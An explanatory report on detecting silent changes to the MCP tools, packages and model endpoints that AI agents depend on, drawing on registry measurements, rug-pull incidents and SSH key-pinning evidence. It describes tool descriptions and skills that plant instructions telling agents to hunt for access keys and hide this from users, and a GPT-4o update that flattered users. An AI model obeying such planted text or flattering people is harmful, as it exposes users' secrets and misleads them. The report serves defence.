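# Detecting silent changes in the tools and models that AI agents depend on

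## What an agent depends on and where it can change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The model produces only text, so to send an email or query a database it needs tools, which are functions in ordinary software that the agent can call. Most agents use a rented model. The deployer (the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it connects to) reaches the model through a model endpoint, a network address where a provider answers requests with a named model. An agent therefore depends on software that other people own and can change whenever they like. A silent change is one that reaches the agent without anyone telling or asking the deployer. Most methods for detecting silent changes predate AI agents and come from remote login, the web and software distribution.

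Many agents find and call external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for such traffic, and in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the program on the agent's side that lists and calls them. The client is normally one component of a larger AI application, such as a chat assistant or code editor. The Model Context Protocol documentation distinguishes local servers, which run on the same machine as the application, from remote ones, which run elsewhere and typically serve many clients. This matters for detection because a deployer can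 open the files of a local server but not those of a remote one.

### One email, from the tool list to the mailbox

For example, a small company might use an AI assistant to answer letters from customers. On Monday, an employee connects the assistant to a remote MCP server that offers one tool, `send_email`. The employee approves the tool after reading its description.

When the client connects, it sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a definition contains a name, usually a plain-language description, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields a call may contain (recipient, subject and body for the email tool). The application then gives the model these definitions along with the user's request. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), emphasises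 that the model chooses among tools by reading this text. The model also reads any descriptions nested inside the schema. A definition therefore serves as an instruction to the model as well as a label for people, and anyone who edits it can change the agent's behaviour without changing any code.

A user now asks the assistant to tell a customer that her refund is on its way. The application sends the user's message and the tool definitions to the model endpoint. The model returns a structured request to call `send_email` with the three fields filled in. The client passes this call to the server in a `tools/call` message, and the server's code hands the email to a mail service, which sends it. The server then returns a short text, perhaps "Message sent", which the application feeds back to the model.

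The client has access to the tool's definition, the fields it sent and the text that came back, but not to the email itself. The server's author chose the wording "Message sent", and it would be the same if the message had gone to two people.

On Friday the tool begins to send a blind copy of every email to an outside address. A real package, postmark-mcp, changed in the same way. The security company Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised and that version 1.0.16 added the blind copy.

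### Where the change can sit

The company's chance of noticing depends on where somebody made the Friday change.

| Layer | What might happen on Friday | What the client can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The schema gains a blind-copy field, and the description tells the model always to fill it in | All of it, once the client fetches the list again |
| Code behind the tool | The definition stays the same and the code adds the copy | The files of a local server; nothing of a remote one |
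| Packages the code uses | A mail library adds the copy | The installed files of a local server; nothing of a remote one |
| Network host | The tool's traffic goes to a different machine | The address the client contacts, and nothing beyond it |
| Model weights | The same model name now stands for a retrained model that addresses emails less reliably | The answers, and the name the provider reports |
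| Model serving | The provider compresses the model, adds a standing instruction or passes some requests to another model | The answers, and whatever the provider reports |

The tool definition is the only layer of a remote tool that the client sees in full, but the client may not check it for changes. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that has declared support for change notices should send one when its tools change, and the client then fetches the new list. According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the specification neither requires nor suggests that the client ask the user to consent again. The client also relies on the server to report its own changes. Without a notice, a client may keep using its stored copy for a while; the sample response in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* allows five minutes. *ETDI* (2025),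 a proposal for tightening tool approval, says that standard clients typically do not fetch and verify the full definition before each call.

A person might not look, either. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes some applications that list every tool with its description and parameters, and others that show only the server's name, its connection status and an on/off switch. Many applications also display a call's fields and ask for confirmation before making it. The user could then see a new blind-copy address in the fields, but not a copy that the server's code adds afterwards. Some programs don't ask for confirmation at all. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) tested several agent programs on deleting a note under their default approval settings. The coding agent opencode and four developer kits deleted it without asking. Two other coding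 agents, Crush and Codex CLI, asked first when run interactively.

Whether a company can check a tool's code and packages for changes depends on where the server runs. With a local server, the company holds the files and can compare them from one day to the next, including third-party libraries. But this comparison can miss instructions that a program fetches over the network while it runs. With a remote server, the company has no files to compare. The public MCP registry, a directory from which users install servers by name, does not make up for this. Kraishan (2026) showed in *Same Name, Different Server* that the registry keeps a version history of descriptions, packages and network addresses but holds no tool definitions.

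A client can only partly see which hosts it depends on. It knows the address it contacts, and on an encrypted connection it checks a certificate, a signed document showing that the machine at the other end controls that domain name. It cannot see which other machines the server contacts. Kraishan also found servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not report such a move to clients that have already installed the server. The name a server gives for itself does not reliably identify it either. The MCP developer documentation describes that name as "self-reported and unverified" and rules out using it for security.

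The same difficulty applies even more fully to the model. Its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, normally stay on the provider's machines. The client sends text and receives text labelled with a model name that the provider supplies. The agent also depends on how the provider serves the model. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, which saves memory but can shift the answers. A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the user's text. Routing decides which machine or model handles a request.

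Any of these can change an agent while the weights stay the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained about its quality for six weeks in 2026, although neither the weights nor the programming interface had changed. Anthropic said one cause was an added system-prompt instruction to be less wordy, which hurt code quality.

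When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, some requests about advanced AI development were routed to a less capable model without notice to the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces this practice to a 319-page safety document. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and that it could target invisible ones more narrowly. Anthropic then called its choice of invisible safeguards the wrong tradeoff and made the switch visible, so a client can now learn of such a switch, but only because the provider decided to report it.

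### Four kinds of cause

People with different intentions can make the same change. A benign update is an improvement that works as its author intended. The NSA observes that end users often remain unaware of changes to servers they have approved, "whether malicious or benevolent", so an unannounced change is not by itself evidence of bad faith. A careless update, such as the instruction to be less wordy, does harm that nobody intended.

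A provider is compromised when an outsider has taken control of its server, publishing account or signing key. Kraishan cites older package collections, where attackers have taken over a maintainer's account and published a malicious release under the maintainer's name.

The remaining cause is a change in a provider's owner or purpose. Many websites loaded a small script from the domain polyfill.io, which went to a new owner in February 2024, according to Cloudflare. SecurityWeek later reported that the domain was injecting malicious code into more than 100,000 sites. A provider's purpose can also change under the same owner. SC Media reported that the publisher of postmark-mcp uploaded both the clean versions and the malicious one. Writers on MCP use the term "rug pull" for a hostile change to a tool after its approval.

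### What a signature proves

The usual defence against tampering is cryptographic and uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data computed by a public algorithm. The widely used algorithm SHA-256 turns a file of any practical size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Adding one comma to a tool description produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one.

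Digital signatures use two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the data. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature fits exactly this data and could only have come from the matching private key. A pin is a stored key or hash that a client checks later versions against.

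Suppose that the email provider signs each release, and Friday's arrives with a valid signature. This tells the company only that someone with the private key signed this exact file. If an intruder had broken into the download server and replaced the release without having the key, the check would have failed. But an intruder who also stole the key can sign a malicious release correctly. Someone who buys the provider gets the key along with the other assets, so the new owner's signatures are also valid.

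A stable name fails for much the same reason. Whoever controls a domain can obtain a valid certificate for it, so a website that trusted polyfill.io by name still trusted it after the sale. MCP relies on names even more than it should, since Shen and colleagues note that the protocol does not require servers to have a cryptographic identity and that trust rests on a web address or a local path.

An agent that pins the provider's public key will accept a changed package if the new release carries that key. Pinning the package's hash instead makes the agent reject any later change to the package, whoever made it, including a spelling correction.

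### Three questions for a detector

A detector checks whether a tool or model has changed by comparing current data with data it stored earlier, so it can only detect changes that appear in that data. If the company pinned the hash of the email tool's definition, but Friday's change is in the server's code, the hash still matches. A second company that first connects on Friday has no earlier data to compare. If it follows trust on first use, which means accepting whatever appears at first contact, it will store the altered tool as its reference.

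A server might show one tool definition to auditors and another to a chosen customer. Security engineers call this equivocation. A client cannot establish it from its own records, because the evidence is in what other clients received. Under MCP's current rules, a tool list must not vary between connections, but it may vary with the caller's authorisation, for instance to leave out tools the caller has no permission to use. An honest server can therefore give two clients different lists. Requests also now carry the client's name and version, which a dishonest server could easily use to tell callers apart. The NSA describes a demonstration server that offered a harmless instruction at installation and a malicious one after its second use. A new user and an established one would have seen different tools on the same day, even though the server applied the same rule to both. A tool can also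 be harmful when everyone gets the same version. Everyone who installed version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp got the code that added a blind copy to their emails.

A hash cannot show whether a change matters, because it differs as completely for a corrected comma as for a new blind-copy field. Somebody has to read the difference or test what the tool now does, and whether it matters depends on what the agent is for. A change can matter even when the provider is honest. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) observes that almost all MCP applications enable new tools as soon as a server adds them, and gives the example of a remote server whose update adds a tool for deleting code repositories. Even if every customer receives the same update, each of their agents can now delete a repository, although no deployer has agreed to that.

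## How often tools and models change, and what has gone wrong

Deployers need to know how often their tools change to decide how closely to watch them. The public MCP registry is the easiest place to find out because it keeps old versions of its entries. Two researchers measured it in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Half of the servers changed in one measurement, while three quarters never changed in the other.

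### Two measurements of one registry

Kraishan downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it was eleven months old and held 21,643 servers. For the 8,900 that had published more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the one before it on the three things the registry records: a short description, the packages to install and the network addresses to contact. At least one of the three had changed in 51.1% of those 8,900 servers. Kraishan calls a change silent when the identifiers stay the same but the text or the destination changes, and 40.6% had at least one silent change.

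The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds. This definition counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs, so descriptions were involved in about nine out of ten cases. The registry's description is a blurb of at most 100 characters, separate from the tool definition that a model reads.

The servers that moved to a different host under the same registry name matter more for security. Kraishan counted 370 of them, or 4.2%. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves were hostile and expects that most were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. Capping the number of comparisons per server at 20 barely changed the figure, so it does not depend on a few publishers that release very often (one had released 1,159 versions).

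Kraishan also searched the servers' source code for 31 patterns that suggest a security weakness. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious weakness (the number of servers with one divided by the number without). This is weak evidence of a link, because only 56% of the scanner's findings were real in a sample that Kraishan checked by hand. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of code in each server, and Kraishan separately found that larger code bases had higher odds of a finding. Kraishan attributes both frequent changes and weak code to immature development. A deployer could reasonably look more closely at a server that changes often, but the changes are not evidence of harm.

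For the second measurement, reported in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) took 120 snapshots of the registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026 and hashed every entry in each one. Of the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough snapshots, 75.2% never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. On average, 11.9% of the servers listed on a given day had changed 30 days later, and three non-overlapping periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. Only 3.3% had changed their description.

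Kraishan's and Bharti's figures appear to conflict mostly because they use different denominators. Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out the 12,743 servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed, which is close to the 24.8% that changed in Bharti's data. The agreement is only rough, since the two researchers covered different periods and compared different fields.

Kraishan reports a median of 0 days until a server's first change. This median covers only servers that changed, at least half of which did so on the day they were first published. Bharti's data fit this pattern. New servers changed 38 times per 1,000 server-days in their first week, compared with 6.9 times by week ten. Part of that drop is because the two figures cover different servers, but the rate still fell from 20.2 to 6.9 in one group that Bharti could follow throughout. Developers probably publish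 a server, notice a mistake and correct it within hours. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that has since changed. That would be true for someone who installs a server within hours of its publication, but a user who installs it in the third month reviews the corrected version.

### Why a daily rate overstates the monthly one

On a typical day, 1.465% of the entries in Bharti's data changed. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by compounding, as one would with interest. If 1.465% of entries change each day, then 98.535% stay the same, and the share that has changed after 30 days should be:

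1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 0.358

This prediction of 35.8% is three times what Bharti observed, and the gap grows over longer periods.

| Days | Changed, by compounding | Changed, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The formula assumes that every server has the same chance of changing each day, regardless of its history. In a hypothetical registry of 100 servers where one changes daily and the other 99 never change, the daily rate is 1%. The formula predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, but only one will have. The daily rate counts every change, while an auditor wants to know how many servers have changed at least once. In Bharti's data, 4,652 servers changed a total of 15,805 times, an average of 3.4 times each.

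Differences in how often servers change always make the formula underestimate the share that stays unchanged. Suppose each server i has its own daily probability of changing, p_i. The expected share of servers still unchanged after n days is the average of (1 − p_i)^n. Because this function is convex (its graph curves upwards), its average is at least as large as its value at the average probability, which the formula uses.

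To estimate the effect roughly, suppose 5% of servers make 61% of the changes, another 20% make the rest, and the remaining 75% make none. At the same overall daily rate, about 17% of servers would change within 30 days. The measured figure is even lower, as expected, because rates also vary within these groups and changes come in bursts. Kraishan found a median gap of one day between a server's changed versions.

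### Why rechecking the busiest servers misses most changes

Although 5% of servers make 61% of the changes, an auditor who rechecks only the servers with the most past changes would miss most of those that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and then recorded which ones changed afterward. The top 5% included 26% to 29% of the known servers that went on to change. That share falls to 13% to 17% when servers that joined the registry after the ranking are counted, because roughly half of the servers that changed were new and had no history to rank.

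The result was worse for descriptions, even though a past change predicts a future one. Among servers that had rewritten their description in the first half of the period, 13.8% did so again in the second half, against 2.8% of the others. But only about 5% of servers had rewritten theirs in the first half. At these rates, a registry of 1,000 servers would contain 50 with a past change, and about 7 of them would change again. The other 950 would produce about 27 changes. Rechecking only those 50 would catch about a fifth of all the changes, close to what Bharti measured.

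Bharti recommends comparing the hash of every description with the hash of the version an auditor last judged, and also rescreening the whole registry on a schedule. The first task is small, since about 39 descriptions a day changed in a registry of 19,000. Bharti's own scanner lacked this comparison, and 747 of its 18,543 stored verdicts applied to text that was no longer published. About half of those 747 were out of date from the start, because the scanner had been reading a delayed copy of the registry.

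### Changes to the tools themselves

Neither researcher could track changes to tool definitions, because the registry does not store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by collecting 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and comparing the tools in each server's early versions with those in its latest. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn 22.1%, so 54.6% were no longer available in the form the first users would have approved.

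This does not give a monthly rate, because the histories vary in length. It also overstates what deployers experience, since a company that stays on one version of a local package does not receive later changes. A company that uses a remote server cannot choose to stay on one version. Liu and colleagues also tested remote servers on the hosting platform Smithery weekly for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. These failures are not silent changes, because a deployer will notice when a server stops answering.

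Liu and colleagues then tested whether ordinary changes affect agents. They used a language model to produce altered versions of 123 servers, based on the kinds of change they had seen, and gave agents the same tasks on the old and new versions. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools hurt performance most, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. Deployers therefore have reason to want notice of changes even from publishers they trust.

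### Packages that turned hostile

Hostile changes are much rarer than ordinary ones. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 registry servers for openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions and found none, though the scanner would miss disguised ones. The confirmed cases are few enough to examine individually.

The postmark-mcp package began adding a blind copy to every email two days after its first release. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the hostile version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. This was much faster than the pattern Koi described, in which tools stay legitimate for months before they turn. Koi's automated scanner detected a change in the new version's behaviour, and by 25 September the package was gone from npm. Users were exposed for at most about eight days before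 the discovery, but copies already installed kept sending the emails.

Nobody knows how many people it affected. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which Koi itself presents as a guess.

The code that Snyk published shows which checks could have caught the change. The attacker put the extra address inside the function that sends the email and left it out of the tool's input schema. After sending, the tool reported success and named only the intended recipient. Release 1.0.18 of the server also reported its version as 1.0.0. A client that compared tool definitions would have found no difference, but a hash of the package's files would have changed. The blind copies would also have appeared in the deployer's own email logs. A user could have avoided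 the package without detecting any change, because Postmark, the email company whose name it used, had never published its MCP server on npm.

Koi's scanner found a second case within days. A package that let an agent run commands on the user's computer appeared on 6 September 2025 and worked as described. Koi reported that on 30 September the publisher added two hidden connections that gave an outsider the same access. One opened during installation, so even someone who installed the update only to examine it gave the outsider access to their computer.

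In both cases, the attacker had owned the package from the beginning. A trusted product can also become malicious after someone buys it. The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending unused tabs, had about two million users when its developer sold it in June 2020. That October, the new owner released a version that loaded code from an outside server. Users noticed within weeks that the version in Chrome's store did not match the project's public source code. Google removed the extension in February 2021, about four months after the change.

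Outsiders can also insert malicious code into a genuine package. In November 2025, a worm that spread through npm infected the MCP server of Postman, which makes developer tools, according to an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities (*Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)*, 2025).

### Confirmed cases from 2026

The clearest rug pull of 2026 involved agent skills, folders of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to an attacker who copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. On 5 July the copies were still harmless and had begun to get installs on skills.sh, a public directory run by Vercel. On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched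 the computer for passwords and access keys.

Zenity noticed three weeks later, on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills to see what they did. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs, but that is the total for several skills, not the number of individual users.

The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Scanners caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. So the change on skills.sh probably didn't last three weeks because the attacker hid it well. Security companies routinely scan new PyPI packages, while far fewer people seem to have been checking skills.

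*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that, in August, changed its tool definitions after clients had started using it. The server offered to format and summarise text. It counted each client's calls, and after the third it began to return tool descriptions with instructions for the agent to look for access keys and hide this from the user. The server's code never changed, because its author had included the hostile text from the start. A reviewer who made one or two test calls would have seen only a harmless tool, as with the demonstration server that the NSA described. A client that stored the first definitions and compared them with the new ones after every refresh would have caught the change.

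The attacker tried to spread this server by proposing 23 changes to unrelated software projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Twenty-one concerned configuration files, and two were submissions to directories or lists. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, published its warning two days later. None of the projects had merged the changes when Pillar checked. Configuration files are an attractive target. The code editor Cursor, for example, once failed to ask for approval again when someone altered a server entry that the user had already approved.

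A third case came to light the next day. OSV's *Malicious code in @kolbo/mcp (npm)* (2026) describes a working MCP server whose version 1.57.1 had extra code after its normal login code. This code looked up an Ethereum transaction, derived the attacker's current network address from it, and ran whatever program that address supplied. The attacker could change what the package did at any time without touching the installed files. Amazon's scanning service found it. OSV lists only this version as malicious and does not explain how the code got in, so it may have been a rug pull or a break-in.

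Many malicious servers never change. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes supposed cryptocurrency tools that install malware as soon as they start, before the agent makes its first call. A detector that looks for differences from the first version would not flag these servers.

### Models that changed under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first widely read measurement of a changing model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first version, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

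The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. When they added composite numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite". Neither model was really checking whether the numbers were prime, and only the default guess had changed. A similar objection applied to the programming test. The share of answers that ran directly as code fell sharply, mainly because the June model wrapped its code in formatting marks. These objections refute the claim that GPT-4 had lost ability, but not the claim that its behaviour had changed. A few formatting marks can cause an agent to fail if it passes a model's answer straight to another program.

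A change in April 2025 was much more obvious. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April, and users quickly began posting examples of the model flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later said that its tests before release had looked good and that none of them specifically measured flattery, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

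Subtler faults took longer to detect. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic had difficulty telling these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate faults in how it served its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that these faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

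According to Anthropic's dates, reproduced in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), the longest fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. Some users suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving money when demand was high. The company denied this, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*).

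These faults were hard to detect partly because they did not affect everyone. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing fault reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. A deployer who sent one test question in that hour would probably have reached a healthy server, and would have needed repeated statistical tests to see the problem. The repairs also reached customers at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and Anthropic also sells it through other companies' clouds. FAUN.dev dates the first routing fix to 4 September, but its completion on Google's cloud to 16 September and on Amazon's to 18 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) had marked the incident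 as resolved on 17 September, the day before the Amazon fix was complete. For two weeks, customers of different clouds could get different behaviour from the same named model, although nobody intended this.

In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately switched some Claude Fable 5 requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. The public learned of this hidden switch from people who read Anthropic's safety document. A test of the model's answers could easily have missed it, because it affected only those requests. A deployer who checked the model every day with questions about arithmetic or customer service would have kept getting answers from Fable 5 itself.

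## Remembering the first version seen: the evidence from SSH

Secure Shell (SSH), the usual protocol for logging in to remote servers, has relied on trust on first use since the 1990s. Anyone who pins an agent's tools faces the same two problems as SSH users: the first version may already be bad, and someone has to decide what to do when a later version differs.

### How the check works

Every SSH server has a key pair called its host key. When a client connects, the server sends the public key and proves that it holds the private key. The client then looks up the server's name in its own records. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) describes the three possible outcomes.

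When a user first connects to a server, the SSH client has no key on record for that server's name. It shows the user a fingerprint of the server's key, which in current versions is a 43-character hash, and asks whether to continue. Before answering, the user should get the correct fingerprint from the server's administrator another way, such as by phone, and compare the two. If the user types "yes", with or without checking, the client saves the name and key in a file called `known_hosts`.

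On later connections, the client compares the key it receives with the saved one. If they match, it connects without displaying a message about the key.

If the keys differ, the client prints a large warning and refuses to connect. The warning gives two possible explanations, that someone is intercepting the connection or that the host key has simply changed. To regain access, the user can add the correct new key by hand. Deleting the old entry and reconnecting is easier, but the client then treats the server as new and saves whatever key it receives.

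Each entry in `known_hosts` therefore began with a separate act of trust. For *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, Schechter, Jung and colleagues collected these files from 2,477 user accounts and found 37,765 entries, or about 15 per account. The 5% of users with the most entries had together connected to over 75% of all the addresses.

### What a matching key proves

A match proves that the machine at the other end holds the same private key as the machine the client first met, but not that the first machine was the right one. If an attacker intercepts the first connection and reads the traffic while passing it on to the real server (a man-in-the-middle attack), the client saves the attacker's key. It then accepts the attacker on later connections without a warning, and shows a warning when it first connects directly to the real server.

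A matching key also gives no information about the server's software, because the owner can replace every program and keep the key. Several machines can share a key. Tatu Ylonen, who invented SSH, reports in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (2019) that one technically skilled organisation had 30,000 hosts with the same key. A deployer who pinned only the key of a remote tool server would notice if the server moved to a machine with a different key, but not if someone edited a tool definition.

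An attacker can also make a changed key look like a new one. Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, describes a tool that intercepts a connection and advertises a different version of the SSH protocol. Keys for the two versions have different fingerprints, so the client finds no stored key to compare. The user sees the mild question about an unknown key instead of the attack warning. An agent's client that stores pins by tool name would have a similar weakness, since a renamed tool would have no earlier version on record.

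### Field evidence on changed keys

The scheme depends on what people do when the warning appears. The most often cited evidence is Gutmann's article "Do Users Verify SSH Keys?", in which he concludes that they do not.

Gutmann had planned an experiment on fingerprints that closely resemble the real one, and approached two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. To establish a baseline, he asked their IT support staff how many users had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it had changed in the past several years. The staff could not remember any case or find a record of one. Gutmann dropped the experiment because near-matches could not reduce the number of users who checked below zero.

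This is weak evidence for such a general claim. It rests on the memory and records of support staff at two organisations, and Gutmann does not say how many keys had changed. Some users may have checked a key without contacting the help desk, by asking a colleague or comparing the fingerprint with the one on another computer. Nobody staged an attack, so the result does not show how many users would have fallen for one.

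Later work has added little evidence. Ylonen writes that users do not understand the warnings and that even experts find verification too cumbersome to do reliably, but he bases this on Gutmann's article and his own experience. For *SSH-Passkeys*, Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner (2025) watched 40 computer science students set up SSH access. They list failure to verify the server's fingerprint among the errors but give no count, and the students were connecting to new servers, not to servers whose keys had changed. *Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) cites usability studies in which web users often ignored security warnings, but web users are generally less aware of security than SSH users, and a browser warning is a different message.

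### GitHub's new key

In 2023, a legitimate change set off the attack warning for many people at once. GitHub hosts software projects, and many developers use SSH to fetch and submit code there. At about 05:00 UTC on 24 March, GitHub replaced one of its host keys. According to its post *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the private key had briefly appeared in a public repository, apparently by accident, and the company had no reason to believe anyone had abused it.

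GitHub had host keys of three types and replaced only the RSA key, so users of the other two types noticed nothing. RSA users got the full warning about a possible attack, as IT World Canada's *Can’t log into GitHub?* reported that day. GitHub did not say how many RSA users there were.

At least one of them, Dave Mitchell, a developer of the Perl programming language, stopped to check. He wrote to a mailing list that he could "fix" the problem by deleting the saved key, but first wanted to know whether GitHub had changed its key or he was seeing an attack. Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. So some people do verify changed keys, but one programming language developer is little evidence of how users in general behave.

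Automated jobs had no user present to deal with the new key. In a thread on a mailing list hosted by Argonne National Laboratory (Johnson, 2023, *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*), one participant mentions more than 100 emails about jobs that had failed because of the change. Wikimedia's *Github has changed their ssh RSA host key* (2023) records that the change affected the copying of its code to GitHub. Wikimedia fixed this by replacing one line in its central configuration, which was much easier than asking every user to edit a file.

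The timing made verification harder. GitHub acknowledges that the new key was briefly visible from about 02:30 UTC, during preparations. Anyone who saw the warning then would not have found GitHub's announcement, because GitHub wrote it after completing the replacement.

In this case the key changed because GitHub was fixing a problem, and the greater danger was to clients that still had the old public key on record. Anyone who had copied the leaked private key could have intercepted those clients' connections and posed as GitHub. The clients would have found that the key matched and connected without a warning.

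GitHub published the new key and its fingerprint on its website, and gave a command for downloading the key over an encrypted web connection. Both routes rely on GitHub's web certificate rather than the SSH key, so users could check the new key independently. A user who simply deleted the old entry and reconnected did not have this protection.

### Laboratory evidence on comparing fingerprints

Several experiments have tested people on a narrower skill, telling two fingerprints apart when asked to. An attacker cannot practically produce a key with the same fingerprint as the real one, but can generate many keys and keep the one whose fingerprint looks most similar.

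Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues gave 1,047 online participants pairs of fingerprints to compare in six text formats (*An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, 2016). More than 10% missed attacks on hexadecimal strings, the mix of digits and the letters A to F that SSH then used. Fewer than 3% missed attacks with the best format, which turns the hash into odd but grammatical English sentences.

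Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, had 162 people compare strings of 20, 40 or 60 digits. The 60-digit strings copied the format used by the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp. Each participant judged 20 pairs, of which 12 were identical, four were completely different and four differed in a single block of five digits just past the middle.

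| Length | Near-matches wrongly accepted | Identical pairs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 2.7% |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 2.0% |

With 60 digits, 17 of the 54 participants accepted all four near-matches. Turner and colleagues report that participants in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues (2017) missed 35% of attacks on 48-digit strings. Dechand and colleagues' participants missed only 6.3% with 34 digits, but Turner and colleagues suggest that they were more attentive, since they also took longer.

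These error rates do not mean that longer fingerprints are less secure. With the apps' method of calculation, an attacker would need about 2^29 hash computations to produce the 20-digit near-match, which an ordinary computer can do. The 60-digit near-match would take about 2^95, more than almost any attacker could manage. Without that computation, the attacker's fingerprint would be completely different from the real one, and most people notice that. Turner and colleagues used pairs of completely different fingerprints to test attention, and excluded 22 of the 184 people who finished because they got at least one of these pairs wrong.

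The experiments also leave out the hardest part of the task. Participants saw both strings side by side and knew they had to compare them, whereas an SSH user sees one string and has to find the other. Even a determined user can fail at that stage. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) describes a study of Signal in which 21 of 28 computer science students could not verify their contact's key.

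The difficulty people have comparing strings hardly matters for agent tools, because software can compare two hashes exactly. A person only has to judge whether a difference is acceptable, and the laboratory studies did not test that judgment.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

Suppose an administrator connects regularly to 100 servers. Each server has a 10% chance per year of a legitimate key change, and attackers intercept connections to one server per 1,000 server-years. These inputs are only illustrative. In one year, the administrator can expect:

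- legitimate changes: 100 × 0.10 = 10
- attacks: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1
- share of warnings caused by attacks: 0.1 / (10 + 0.1) = 1/101, or about 1%

The administrator sees about ten harmless warnings a year and one attack in ten years, so always accepting the new key is right 100 times out of 101. If a proper check takes ten minutes, catching that one attack takes about 17 hours of checking. That much checking is reasonable for a bank's payment server but probably not for a test machine, and SSH shows the same warning for both.

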